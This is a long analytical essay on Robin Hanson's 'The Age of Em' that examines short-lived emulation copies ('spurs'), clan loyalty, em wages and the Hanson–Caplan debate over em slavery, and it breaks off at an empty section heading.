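# Spurs and Em Clans in Robin Hanson's "The Age of Em"

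## What are ems, spurs and clans?

*The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018) is a book by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, about a future economy in which computer emulations of human brains, or "ems", do nearly all the work. To make an em, a company scans a particular person's brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, then runs a computer model that passes signals along the same connections in the same way. If the model is good enough, it thinks, talks and works as that person would. The idea is an old one in science fiction. Hanson's contribution was to ask what an economist would expect to happen next.

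Most workers in this economy are short-lived ems that Hanson calls "spurs". He said in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that they last only a few hours before they end or retire. Most workers are also copies of the same few hundred people. All the ems copied from one person make up a "clan".

### One lawyer and her copies

Ruth, a hypothetical fifty-year-old lawyer who is very good at commercial leases, is a plausible early candidate for emulation. Hanson told Andy Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that the first companies to make ems would look for people whose skills have many paying customers, and he named software engineers and lawyers. Ruth, the *original*, agrees to a scan that destroys her brain, as Hanson expects the first scans to do. The next day the company switches on the model of her brain, and the first em of Ruth wakes up remembering the previous day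 as Ruth. Hanson thinks the em would need some convincing that it was the emulation.

The company can now copy this em onto any suitable hardware. Each copy has all of Ruth's memories and habits up to the moment of copying, then has its own experiences. Five hundred law firms each hire a copy. One copy checks leases for a property company. She stops work in the evening, sleeps, and comes back the next morning remembering the day before, which makes her a *continuing em*.

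Every morning this Ruth has more to read than she can manage, so she makes a copy of herself. For an instant the two are the same in every respect: both remember deciding to make a copy, and one of them then finds that she is it. She is the *spur*. She reads one long lease and writes a page of notes, and by the end of the day she has either ended, meaning that the operator stops her for good and never runs that copy again, or retired to a much slower and cheaper existence. The continuing em gets the page of notes. She does not get the afternoon, or whatever the spur learned about reading leases. In Hanson's main scenario nobody can merge two minds back into one; he treats merging briefly, as a variation. (He expects ems to see the end of a spur as a stretch of time they chose not to remember, and not as a death, which is a claim that needs an argument of its own.)

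The five hundred ems with steady jobs and every spur and retiree together make up the Ruth *clan*. Hanson expects the thousand most productive clans to take most of the wages in the em economy, because an employer who can hire any number of copies of the best lawyer has little use for the hundredth best. He also expects these clans to go by single names, as celebrities do.

### Speed, tweaks and wages

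Since an em is software, its operator can run it fast or slow. In one hour of clock time, a "kilo-em" experiences a thousand hours and a "milli-em" a thousandth of an hour. Hanson takes kilo-em speed to be typical for work. He estimates that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed over the range from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster.

Because an em's running cost is proportional to its speed, a task costs the same at any speed. If running an em at human speed costs *k* per hour, running it at speed *s* costs *k* × *s* per hour of clock time. But a task that takes *h* hours of subjective time, meaning time as the em experiences it, takes only *h*/*s* hours of clock time. The total cost is (*k* × *s*) × (*h*/*s*), or *k* × *h*, so employers in effect buy subjective hours. An eight-hour lease review costs the same whether the spur spends eight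 hours on it at human speed or 29 seconds as a kilo-em. Slow retirement is cheap because a retired Ruth running at a thousandth of human speed costs a thousandth as much per calendar year.

Hanson also assumes that ems are hard to alter. Brains are complicated and engineers will understand them poorly, so they can copy Ruth, pause her, erase her or speed her up, but they cannot combine her legal knowledge with somebody else's patience. They can apply *mind tweaks*, small changes to the brain model that work much as a drug does. Much of his analysis depends on this assumption, because if ems stay recognisably human, what economists and psychologists know about humans still applies to them. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of 2016, doubted that tweaks would stay distinct from redesigns. He suggested that a stimulant aimed at just the right part of the brain,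 with no body to suffer the side effects, might leave a worker unable to think about anything except the job.

Suppose that law firms pay wages of ten times what it costs to run a Ruth. Her clan can rent more hardware, start another Ruth and keep most of the difference. Any other clan with a decent lawyer can do the same, and the clans keep adding copies until the wage falls close to the running cost. Economists call a wage that barely keeps the worker alive a subsistence wage. For an em, it covers hardware, energy and cooling, and about half of it goes on hardware. A clan with no rivals could keep its price up by refusing to make more copies, which is presumably why Hanson ties the timing of the fall in wages to the number of competitors. By the time companies have scanned about 1,000 humans who compete for jobs and found about 1,000 useful tweaks, he expects almost all wages to be within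 roughly a factor of four of the running cost.

An em on a subsistence wage is poor in an odd way. It need never be hungry, ill or in pain, and a virtual penthouse costs it next to nothing. But it lacks time, because it has to work hard for at least half of its waking hours to pay for its own existence. Hanson grants that governments could stop this poverty by limiting how many copies anyone may make, but he thinks the limit would have to be global and would need a level of surveillance that is hard to manage.

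### Hanson's method and his odds

Hanson makes one large assumption, that emulations are cheap, and tries to be conventional about everything else. He applies standard results from physics, computer science, economics and other social sciences to a world with ems. Where he has to choose between assumptions, he picks either the most likely or the simplest to reason with. He assumes competitive markets with little regulation because they are simpler, and told Fitch that this was like looking for lost keys under the lamppost because that is where the light is. For the same reason, he describes the em economy once it has settled down and mostly leaves out the transition. He also assumes that ems will do the things people do today for reasons nobody fully understands, such as swearing.

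Each of these steps is reasonable enough, but there are hundreds of them, and a long chain of reasonable guesses can easily end somewhere wrong. Hanson acknowledges this and puts the chance that the forecast is right in every detail at less than one in a thousand. But he expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without that condition, as Scott Alexander quotes him on Slate Star Codex. Taken at face value, these two figures imply that he gave the assumptions about one chance in three, supposing that the analysis is no use at all when they fail. Alexander did not find the stated odds overconfident, but he was bothered by the level of detail, including two pages on how the people of the future will swear.

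### Will ems come before other AI?

The key assumption most open to challenge is about timing. Hanson wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that ems had to come before anyone reached human-level AI by the usual methods of writing and training software, and that his rough guess of a century for ems was not central. In the book, he expected those methods to be less than halfway to human-level AI when ems arrived. He based this on informal conversations in which he asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in the past twenty years. They usually answered 5% to 10% of the way to human ability. At that pace, the full distance would take 200 to 400 years, and a century would cover between a quarter and half of it.

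Alexander thought this was weak, and it is hard to disagree. Published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers pointed to human-level AI in under fifty years, but Hanson set them aside in favour of the views of people he happened to have met. He held emulation to a much lower standard. As far as Alexander could tell, he had not asked any neuroscientists when it might be possible. He also argued that extra research money would not speed AI up much, citing a paper about government funding and crop yields.

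Alexander's other objection was that engineers seldom get to a new technology by copying the biological version. Cars do not run on artificial muscle, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not flap its wings. Hanson has a decent reply. He compares emulation to porting old software to a new computer, where a programmer makes the new machine behave like the old one and the software then runs without anyone having to know how it works. Emulating a brain requires a good scan and a good model of how each type of cell handles signals, but not an understanding of thought. So far nobody has got the cell models right, even for a fly.

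Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes a complete wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, which Google and the Janelia research campus published in September 2026. It is the largest brain map to date and covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*; a human brain has about 86 billion. Within days people were posting videos of the "fly brain" playing computer games, though in many of them a separately trained program did most of the playing. Patrick Mineault (2026) responded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". The map gives the number of connections between any two neurons, but not the strength of each connection, the delay along it or the electrical properties of the cells, so anyone who wants to simulate the fly has to guess these, borrow them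 from other studies or fit them. For this reason, recording what living neurons do is a field of its own, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) treats it separately from mapping and simulation.

The nearest thing to a human em in the news is a Stanford project to build a "digital twin" of the brain, which The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported in November. The team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it. This imaging measures blood flow and magnetic fields far too coarsely to show single cells and their connections, so the resulting model will not be an em of any person.

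AI built without brain scans is much further along. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the odds that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, while Ege Erdil put them at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. These are two people's forecasts and could be wrong by many years, but they would have to be wrong by far more for Hanson's ordering to hold, which now looks very unlikely.

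Hanson was still presenting the scenario in 2026, when he gave a talk in Puerto Rico under the book's full title, which Foresight Institute recorded as *The Age of EM*. In a post on Overcoming Bias some time after the book, he also gave an argument that does not need ems to arrive first. He argued that computers have been taking mental work from humans partly because their hardware keeps improving while the brain's does not. Ems would remove that advantage by running human minds on the same hardware as other software. Mental work is also extremely varied, and older technologies tend to survive for a long time when their uses are varied, as walking has survived the car. So ems should win back many jobs that humans had lost and then lose them again only slowly. Even if ems earned just 10% of world income, he wrote, the book would still be a fair guide to their world. The post gives his original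 unconditional figure as 5%, not 10%, and raises it to 80%.

The argument is weakest on software, because sharing hardware helps an em only at tasks where a brain still gets more done than a rival program on the same machine. Hanson thought there would be plenty of these tasks for a long time, because matching brains at what they do best would take unrealistically large investments. He dismissed as "pretty crazy" the possibility that one team would suddenly invent a general AI and leave everyone else behind. But if several companies develop general AI over a decade and ems arrive later, the ems will find just as little work.

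None of this refutes the book's reasoning, which is conditional. Hanson told MIT IDE that he was working out what the world looks like if ems are the first cheap human-level AI. If they are not, his forecast no longer applies. There is then no reason to expect trillions of ems, or an economy in which spurs do most of the work, since an employer with a cheaper alternative will not pay even for an em's electricity. The argument about copies requires only that someone can copy human minds exactly and run them at low cost, whatever else has been invented by then. If so, one can still ask whether Ruth saves anything by sending a spur to read the lease, and whether the spur would still agree at four in the afternoon to end at five.

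## Why would short-lived copies do most of the work?

Ruth saves money by sending a spur to read the lease. A spur starts out rested and stops when the task is done, so nearly all the hardware time goes into work, while a continuing em also needs hardware for sleep, rest and leisure. Hanson puts the saving at a factor of two or three, but the clan loses whatever the spur learned.

Suppose hardware costs $1 per subjective hour and copying is free. Hanson expects ems to work perhaps 12 hours in a subjective day. Ruth then costs $24 a day, or $2 per hour worked, while a spur costs $1. So giving the job to the continuing Ruth pays only if what she learns in an hour of work is worth more to her clan than the extra $1. If she worked eight hours a day, she would cost $3 per hour worked, which gives the factor of three.

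Handing over the results reduces the saving. The spur needs no briefing, but she has to write up what she found and Ruth has to read it. If an hour with the lease leads to a report that takes ten minutes to write and ten to read, the spur costs $1.17 and Ruth's time costs 33 cents, for a total of $1.50. If writing and reading take twenty minutes each, the total is $2 and there is no saving.

So spurs suit work that starts from what Ruth already knows, teaches her little and ends in a short answer. Checking a standard lease for odd clauses fits this description, but a three-month negotiation with a landlord doesn't, because each call depends on the one before. In June 2016, a reader of the economics site Econlib suggested that one could switch on an em chef, get a recipe and switch it off. Hanson replied that in many jobs workers learn usefully over time about customers, tools and suppliers.

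This lost learning is a slight problem for the claim that spurs would do most of the work, and Hanson's chapter summary gives a figure for the saving but not for the learning. But there are reasons to think the loss is often small. He expects most ems to be near their age of peak productivity, typically a subjective 50 or more, when another year of general experience adds nothing on balance. He also expects brains to grow inflexible with experience, so that an em has to retire within a few subjective centuries. An hour worked by a spur uses up none of Ruth's career. Her clan mostly loses local knowledge, such as which landlord inflates the service charge.

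Copying also makes a lesson worth more if the em who learns it is the one who will be copied. If Ruth makes a thousand spurs a day and each works eight hours, a lesson that makes them 0.0125% more productive repays the extra $1 in a day. So she should handle each new kind of lease herself and leave the repeats to spurs. Spurs could then work nearly all the hours even in a job where experience matters a great deal, as long as enough of the work is repeated.

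### Why about an hour?

Hanson bases his estimate of a typical task's length on research on fatigue. In a passage that Scott Alexander quotes on Slate Star Codex, Hanson writes that mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by 1% per minute of rest. An hour of work therefore lowers performance by about 6%, which takes about six minutes of rest to recover. Hanson infers that workers need to spend about a tenth of the workday on breaks, with not much more than an hour or two between them. He expects many em tasks to take about an hour, and many spurs to last about as long.

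These rates imply one minute of rest for every ten of work, however long the stint, so they don't by themselves make an hour the best length. A spur who ends before she needs a break never takes one, so if fatigue were all that mattered, the shortest spur would be best. Handovers favor longer spurs because each one wastes time. If a handover wastes *m* minutes and the task lasts *T* minutes, the share of time lost to the handover is roughly *m*/*T*. The average loss to fatigue is 0.0005 × *T*, half the final loss because the spur starts fresh. The sum of the two is smallest when *T*² = 2,000 × *m*, which gives a best length of 63 minutes for a two-minute handover and 141 minutes for a ten-minute one. An hour is therefore about right only if handovers are very quick, though in both cases the best length is a matter of hours rather than days.

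The evidence for these rates is weaker than their precision suggests. Hanson cites Trougakos and Hideg (2009), who wrote about breaks during the working day, and Alvanchi and colleagues (2012), who wrote about working hours in construction, which is quite different from reading leases. A steady loss of 0.1% a minute also cannot hold for long, since it would bring a worker to a standstill after 16 hours and 40 minutes. Fatigue is not a fixed property of the brain either. People can feel mentally tired without performing worse, and experimenters have reversed a decline near the end of a long, demanding task by offering money. This suggests that employers can use rewards to counter fatigue, though it is less clear what they could offer a spur.

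Alexander extends this logic. In one of his examples, a surgeon gets one good night's sleep and the hospital saves a copy of her while she is rested. Whenever the working copy gets tired, she finishes the operation, the hospital deletes her, and a fresh copy from that morning starts on the next patient. In another, a "trunk" em spends every day on holiday. Each morning the company makes a thousand copies, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays, yet about 99.9% of the ems are working at any moment. At $1 an hour, the trunk's holiday costs $24 a day, which adds a tenth of a cent to each of the copies' 24,000 hours of work.

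The surgeon example describes the better scheme. By Hanson's figures, the thousand copies would be useless well before the twenty-four hours were up, so the company would do better to replace them every hour or two. An em who is always on holiday also learns nothing about the job. A lawyer in her position would know the law only as it stood on her last day at work, so her knowledge would be out of date once the law changed.

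### Work that depends on forgetting

In some jobs it helps that a spur doesn't share its memories with other copies. Hanson's examples are counselling, auditing and law enforcement. A client could tell a counsellor's spur something shameful, knowing that the original counsellor would never hear it. An auditor's spur could read all of a company's books, sign an opinion and then end, without carrying trade secrets to the next client. A police spur could search private data and report only the legal violations it found.

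Each of these arrangements makes the spur less useful. A counsellor who forgets every session has to start again each time. The police version also depends on who decides what counts as a violation and on whether anyone can stop the spur from reporting more than it should. Privacy also requires that someone turn off backups and that the client have a way to know they are off. Hanson calculates that ems can afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes, so an hour-long spur on that schedule would leave a dozen copies behind.

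Hanson's most elaborate idea of this kind is the *safe*, a sealed computer that lets one em convince another without revealing the reason. He developed the idea in *Bits Of Secrets* on Overcoming Bias, where he called it a "box". Suppose Ruth tells a landlord's agent that her client will walk away if the rent goes above $40 a square foot. The agent thinks she is bluffing. The client's accounts would show whether she is, but Ruth does not want to share them.

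1. Ruth and the agent agree on one yes-or-no question, on how long the safe will run, and on which public records the spurs inside may consult.
2. An operator copies both of them into the sealed computer.
3. Ruth's spur shows the accounts to the agent's spur, who asks questions and checks the records.
4. The agent's spur answers yes or no.
5. At the agreed time the computer sends out that one bit, and the operator erases everything else, including both spurs.

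The agent now has a verdict on the accounts from someone who has seen them and thinks exactly as he does, but he has learned nothing else about them.

Hanson warns that a safe can leak more than its intended answer. If it also reported how confident the agent's spur was, or how long the conversation took, the spur could use that detail to pass on more of the secret. A computer that kept recently used records close at hand could also leak information, because someone outside could test which records had become quicker to open. Even offering to use a safe gives something away. One can add that repeated questions increase the leak. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from a million, so the parties have to limit the number of questions as well as the size of each answer.

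Ruth's spur might also use the privacy to make a threat. Hanson suggests putting an independent judge inside who is hard to hurt and can have the safe return the answer "void". Ruth and the agent must still trust the operator to run faithful copies, keep none of them and erase the machine. Most ems in Hanson's scenario fear mind theft, so putting a full copy of oneself on a stranger's computer is a serious step. The accounts must also be genuine, since Ruth's spur could show forged ones and the agent's spur can check them only against public records. Finally, the agent has to believe that his spur will answer honestly when it has nothing left to gain or lose.

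### Why would a spur work hard?

The same worry applies to ordinary work. Ruth works partly for next month's pay and next year's reputation, but a spur who will end at five will receive neither. On the blog Computational Complexity (2016), Lance Fortnow doubted that faithful copies of humans would want a short working life. Hanson answered that he was assuming cultural adaptation more than rationality, since a culture can pressure people to be content with what it needs from them. This might explain why a spur turns up for work, but not why she would read the forty-third page as carefully as the first.

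One reward an employer can offer a spur is retirement. At $1 per subjective hour, keeping her running at a thousandth of human speed costs $8.76 a year, while using her for an hour saved only $1. At a millionth of human speed, retirement costs less than a cent a year, and she experiences about half a minute in that time. An employer can afford to promise this, but it is not clear how much harder a spur would work for it.

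Bryan Caplan, an economist and a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, had a much nastier answer. Hanson argues in the book that employers today hardly ever use pain to motivate skilled workers, so it is probably not much use. Caplan pointed out that workers whose employers tried it would quit, and an em may have no way to quit. In a later post Caplan spelled out how it might go. Most humans will not see ems as human, he thinks, and neither will their laws. Humans will choose whom to copy and what the copies wake up to. An owner can make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel and see what they achieve, and then hold every other copy to that standard on pain of torture. (Caplan does not believe that ems would be conscious, so he regards this as a great outcome for humans.)

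Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that the best analogy for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, who are not remotely motivated by threats of pain. Pain seems to work only for the most routine physical labour. In Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*, he briefly reviewed the history and found that owners used threats of pain to dictate every action mostly in galleys, mines and cotton fields. Slaves with complex jobs usually had more discretion and kept some of what they earned, because their owners needed their care and judgement and had more to fear from sabotage. Most em jobs would be complex, so Hanson expects full control to be inefficient for them.

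In *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016), Bradley Hansen called some statements in Hanson's review wrong and others open to dispute. For instance, Hanson put slaves at about 10% of the population of the US South, but the 1860 census counted about a third of the people in the slave states as slaves. A third is still a minority, as Hanson says slaves usually were, but it is a large share for a market economy to sustain.

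Hanson also argues that low wages remove most of the profit from owning an em, though how much they remove depends on how low they are. When a reviewer asked whether he meant 50% above subsistence or 1%, Hanson guessed that 10% would be typical. In the example, a spur who costs $1 an hour to run would then earn $1.10, so an owner who paid her nothing would gain ten cents an hour, less the cost of watching and punishing her. But if wages stayed at four times the running cost, the top of the range in the book, the owner could take $3 of every $4.

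The ten cents accounts only for the wage, not for any change in output. If terror made the spur a fifth more productive, her work would be worth $1.32 and the owner would make 32 cents. If it made her a tenth less productive, her work would be worth 99 cents and the owner would lose money even while paying her nothing. At subsistence wages, then, small changes in output determine whether slavery is profitable, so the dispute depends on how fear affects skilled work.

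Caplan's rejoinder to Hanson has some force here. The large literature on motivation that Hanson relies on is about workers who are free to leave, so it cannot show how people would perform if they were not. Caplan's counterexample is the Soviet nuclear programme, where Stalin's scientists worked under threat of death, could not flee, and produced a bomb quickly. He dismisses the low output of the Soviet and Nazi labour camps because, he says, their main purpose was to crush enemies. He argues that skilled slaves were treated more mildly in the past because their owners did not know what they could achieve, as an em's owner would, and because an owner who killed everyone below the 90th percentile would lose nine slaves in ten.

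This is only one example, and nobody can say how much of the scientists' speed was due to fear, because they also had a war-ravaged country to defend and an American design that spies had stolen for them. But Hanson did not address it. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, he only set it beside Caplan's own concession about the camps. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he did ask for any group of workers who were both "robot-like" and outstandingly productive, or any research that found such people, and noted that Caplan had yet to cite a source.

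Caplan's fallback argument, on Econlib (2016), was that owners would copy docile people because a docile slave does not need torturing. Hanson answered in Overcoming Bias' *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility could matter so much only if rebellions were frequent and costly, and that docile people are not the ones an employer wants for work that takes initiative. Either way, slaves would be worse value than free workers. This seems right for jobs that need initiative, but it is weaker for a spur with one lease to read, who needs patience more than initiative and has little chance to rebel. Ronald Bailey, in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, saw resistance to being ended as a huge potential source of conflict, but he also noted that a spur has only the energy and computing time her task requires.

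Hanson also defends his view by arguing that the first scans are destructive, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or die against their will. But he concedes elsewhere that if slavery is legal and somebody enslaves even one productive em, copies of that em could fill a whole slave sector. The other volunteers' good intentions would not prevent this.

Neither economist's example fits a spur very well. Stalin's scientists feared death, but a spur who has agreed to end at five has little to fear from a threat to end her at four. Pain would still frighten her, though the owner would have to pay for every subjective hour of it. Hanson's top performers have careers, reputations and bank accounts that they would keep after a good day's work. A spur leaves all of these to the Ruth who made her, so how hard she works depends on how much she cares what happens to that Ruth.

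## Would copies of one person be loyal to each other?

Hanson thinks copies of one person would be unusually loyal to each other. He expects ems to trust their clans more than people today trust their families, and more than identical twins trust each other. In his scenario, the clan does much of what a bank, a trade union and a family do now. If he is right, the spur with the lease has a reason to read it carefully, because every benefit goes to some version of Ruth.

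### How a thousand people come to do most of the work

Employers can copy the best worker in each field, so in a world of trillions of ems, Hanson's thousand leading clans would typically have billions of members each. In *Boost For Being Best*, on Overcoming Bias, he says that only one person in ten billion is six standard deviations above average, so choosing the world's best person at a job should give a gain of about six standard deviations. (The true share is nearer one in a billion, or about eight people alive today, so his argument still holds.) He adds that even under severe competition, the best em can charge extra for its lead over the second best.

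Familiarity probably widens the common clans' lead. A client who has hired many Ruths knows how she takes criticism and how often she is late, but has hardly any record by which to judge a lawyer from a clan of forty. Hanson expects the common clans to know each other very well and to discriminate against rarer ones, so even a slightly better newcomer might struggle to find work. He also expects large clans to tend to serve mass markets and small ones niches, since a clan needs a billion members to supply a tenth of a market for ten billion clerks. The figure of 1,000 is less certain than the reasoning behind it, because Hanson treats a much larger number of viable clans as a variation on his main scenario.

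### Caplan's docile workers

Hanson predicts what ems will do by analogy with what people do, but employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of people. Caplan asked on Econlib why they wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life who never complain. In that case, he argued, most of the book's details would be roughly the opposite of the truth. The objection is good because it starts from Hanson's own premise that employers will be selective, and the more selective they are, the less we can learn about ems from the average person.

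Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that workers have already varied widely in hours and obedience. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week. Workers in rich countries today take orders that most foragers and farmers would have refused. People still use the present to understand the past, and Hanson thinks they can also use it to understand somewhat more submissive ems.

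Hanson also doubts that extreme docility makes workers more productive. In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, he argues that breaks raise output regardless of motivation, and that a wandering mind helps a worker notice hidden problems. He adds that people who focus only on their task often lose out to colleagues who are better at office politics. This last argument is weak, because losing a promotion to a schemer doesn't make someone less productive, and an employer who could buy a thousand copies of either worker presumably wouldn't choose the schemer.

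Hanson then challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. Caplan had guessed that at least 90% of the details were wrong, and after reading the pages he lowered his estimate to 80%. Hanson set aside four of the 23 quoted passages and counted disagreements on 12 of the other 19, or 63%. Half of the 12 came from the assumption that ems would be robot-like. Without those, the figure fell to 31%.

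All six disagreements about robot-like ems fell on the two pages about clans, teams and identity, though the sample was only five pages and the two people in the argument scored it themselves. So Hanson may be right that docility matters little to most of his book, but it matters a lot to this part. Writing on Econlib about one of those pages, Caplan said he saw no reason for robot-like ems to form clans, because they would belong to their human owners' teams.

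That seems half right. Someone who owned every Ruth would still train one, copy her, charge a single price and answer for her mistakes. The clan would survive as a business, but not as the group of people who trust one another that Hanson describes.

### What a clan does for its members

Hanson makes the clan a unit of finance, liability, politics, wage bargaining and shopping. As a unit of finance, the clan pays to train one Ruth in a new area of law, copies her, and takes a share of what the copies earn. A spur who misreads a lease may well have ended before the client finds out, and a continuing em on a subsistence wage has little worth suing for, so a sensible client would want the clan to be liable for both.

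One vote per em works badly when a candidate's supporters can copy themselves before the election. Hanson thinks weighting votes by em speed is feasible, though it would need intrusive monitoring. He also expects clan members to be less attached to brands, because a clan that buys for millions of people with the same tastes can afford to test products properly.

Clans could also coach their members through voices in their heads, using statistics on how similar copies had fared. In Alexander's example on Slate Star Codex, a copy of Elon Musk looks up how often copies of Taylor Swift say yes to a date with him (87.35%) and then takes advice from a "Council of Musks". Hanson cautions that each work team may develop its own culture, which would make the clan's averages less useful.

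To keep the peace, clans would stop their members from competing or arguing with each other. Hanson expects clans to bond better if members avoid meeting directly, and he suggests having only one em from each clan at any social occasion. A member could ask billions of "super-twins," as Hanson calls them, for help, but she would spend most of her time among strangers.

Alexander describes a retirement scheme in which thousands of copies pool their savings. When they retire, one copy chosen at random survives and the rest disappear. Elsewhere in the review, he supposes that an em costs $100 a year to run at normal speed, has saved $10 and can earn 1% a year. Her savings alone would earn 10 cents a year, enough to run her forever at a thousandth of normal speed. If a thousand copies pool their savings, they have $10,000, which earns $100 a year, enough to run one of them forever at normal speed.

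The pool gives one Ruth a long retirement at a speed where she can talk to people, instead of giving a thousand Ruths about nine hours of experience a year each. The total is the same either way, because a thousand ems at a thousandth of normal speed experience as much time between them as one em at full speed. Whether the pool is worthwhile depends on whether the losers think any part of them continues in the winner. The 999 losers also have to go through with it after the draw, when they have a reason to back out.

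### From similarity to loyalty

Being alike doesn't remove that reason. Two selfish Ruths may have identical values, but they want different things because each wants the money for *herself*. A Prisoner's Dilemma shows the problem exactly, though the example isn't Hanson's. Two Ruths bid for work from the same client, and each can hold to the clan's price (cooperate) or secretly undercut it (defect). The first number in each cell is Ruth's payoff and the second is her copy's.

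| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ruth defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If her copy cooperates, Ruth gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If her copy defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, and her copy can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each.

Suppose Ruth cares about her copy and counts each unit of the copy's payoff as *w* units of her own. Against a copy who cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5, so she cooperates if *w* is above 2/3. Against a copy who defects, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*, so she cooperates if *w* is above 1/4. Cooperating is therefore best whatever the copy does if *w* is above 2/3. If *w* is between 1/4 and 2/3, Ruth would hold the price even if the copy undercut her, but she would still undercut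 a copy who was holding it. A *w* above 2/3 is a high level of concern in a clan of billions, most of whom she will never meet.

Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) gives a reason why copies might care that much. Before Ruth is copied, she has no reason to favour one future copy over the other. Their combined payoff is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do, so she would want each of them to care about the other as much as about herself. But once the copies exist, each can tell which one she is, so Ruth has to rely on training, a binding agreement or already being someone who would care that much about her copy.

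Copies might also trust each other because they tend to choose alike. Suppose Ruth is selfish but thinks there is a probability *p* that her copy will do whatever she does. She can expect 3*p* if she cooperates and 5 − 4*p* if she defects, so cooperating looks better when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. That is easy to believe of a copy made a minute ago. Decision theorists disagree about whether she should reason like this, because her choice doesn't cause her copy's choice. If she considers only what her choice causes, she defects even when *p* is 1.

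Reputation can give copies a reason to be loyal even without affection or an unusual decision theory. If one Ruth cheats a client, other clients will be warier of every Ruth, so the clan has a reason to police its members. Inside the clan, two selfish copies who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation if each threatens to stop cooperating for good after a betrayal. With these payoffs, the threat is enough if the chance of another meeting is at least one half. The threat doesn't deter a spur who ends at five, because she has no next meeting.

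These reasons for loyalty weaken at different rates as copies diverge. Their choices stop matching first, probably within days on questions where recent experience matters. Affection may last longer, especially if the clan cultivates it. Outsiders may keep treating all copies of Ruth as one person for years, until they learn to tell the branches apart.

Hanson doesn't settle whether copies come to feel like different people gradually or in jumps. He expects copies who made a plan together, then split up to carry it out, to feel like the same person, and copies who openly disagree to feel like different people. Clans may therefore discourage open disagreement and dwell on shared childhood memories. That might keep the family together, but discouraging members from pointing out mistakes is especially risky in a clan, because they all have the same blind spots.

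*What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, an essay on Gwern.net, predicts that genetic clones in the same clan would be deeply loyal to each other but would still disagree considerably about politics, because political views are not very heritable. It also suggests that members would have a practical reason to stay, because the clan's accumulated knowledge of its own weaknesses would be built into its schools, recipes and habits, and anyone who left could not take all of it with them. Ems in a clan would start out closer than clones, since they share memories and opinions as well as genes, but they too could lose a lot by leaving a clan that coaches them.

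So Hanson's case for loyalty is strongest for a spur and the Ruth she was copied from that morning, and much weaker for two Ruths who split forty subjective years ago and have worked for rival firms since.

### Who stops a Ruth from undercutting Ruth?

In a comment on Overcoming Bias, a reader suggested to Hanson that copies of one person could undercut each other. Suppose the second-best clan can do an hour of legal work for $1, which just covers the hardware, and copies of Ruth get 10% more done. A client should be willing to pay $1.10 for an hour of Ruth's work. But if the alternative is not to run at all, one copy of Ruth will take $1.09, another will take $1.08, and the clan's margin will disappear. The reader thought one dissenter would be enough to start this, and asked what an em about to be ended had to lose by breaking a contract.

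Hanson answered that clans would pay for their members' training and marketing in return for a fraction of their wages, and that members' contracts would stop them from accepting a wage too low to cover that share. Clans without such contracts would go bankrupt. This explains why surviving clans would want the contracts, but not how they would enforce them against someone with nothing to lose. They might not need to, because a rogue Ruth needs a client and a computer to run on, and the clan could sue the client and the computer's owner, who both have money. The reader's point still holds where such lawsuits aren't possible.

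Another reader asked who would control the money. If an important new technology appeared, the cheapest plan might be for one Ruth to learn it while the clan turned off all the others and made new copies of her. Members with an ordinary wish to survive would vote against this if they had equal votes. Hanson thought clans were the best case for a member-controlled organisation because their members are so similar, but that similarity would also give those about to be turned off a similar reason to object.

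A recent simulation shows how much depends on rules of this kind. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, took 16 software providers that plan routes and made an exact copy of each one's planner. Eight requesters posted 64 paid tasks, which competed for four computing slots. Gurney and Morstatter ran this under three sets of rules:

- In an ordinary market, each copy became a new supplier that owned its skill, did the work and kept the payment. The run ended with 40 participants.
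- Under a licensing rule, the original provider owned the copied skill and took the payment, while a temporary worker with no account did each task and disappeared. There were 24 participants and 64 of these workers, which are the closest thing in the simulation to spurs.
- Under a lineage rule, each copy became a successor that took on its source's standing commitment but not its money. All members of a lineage shared the duty to do a task, and whichever one did it got paid. This run also ended with 40 participants, 16 of them successors.

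All 64 tasks succeeded every time, with the same routes and completion times. The only differences were in who owned, owed and earned what. An exact copy can therefore be a rival, a tool or a relative without any change in the work, and the ability to copy Ruth doesn't by itself create a clan that takes responsibility for her. But Gurney and Morstatter do not cite Hanson, and their planners have no interests that could tempt them to cheat, so the comparison doesn't test his claims. Since no task failed, the run also doesn't show what happens when one member drops a duty that all of them share, which is the case that matters most for a clan.

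### Too much loyalty

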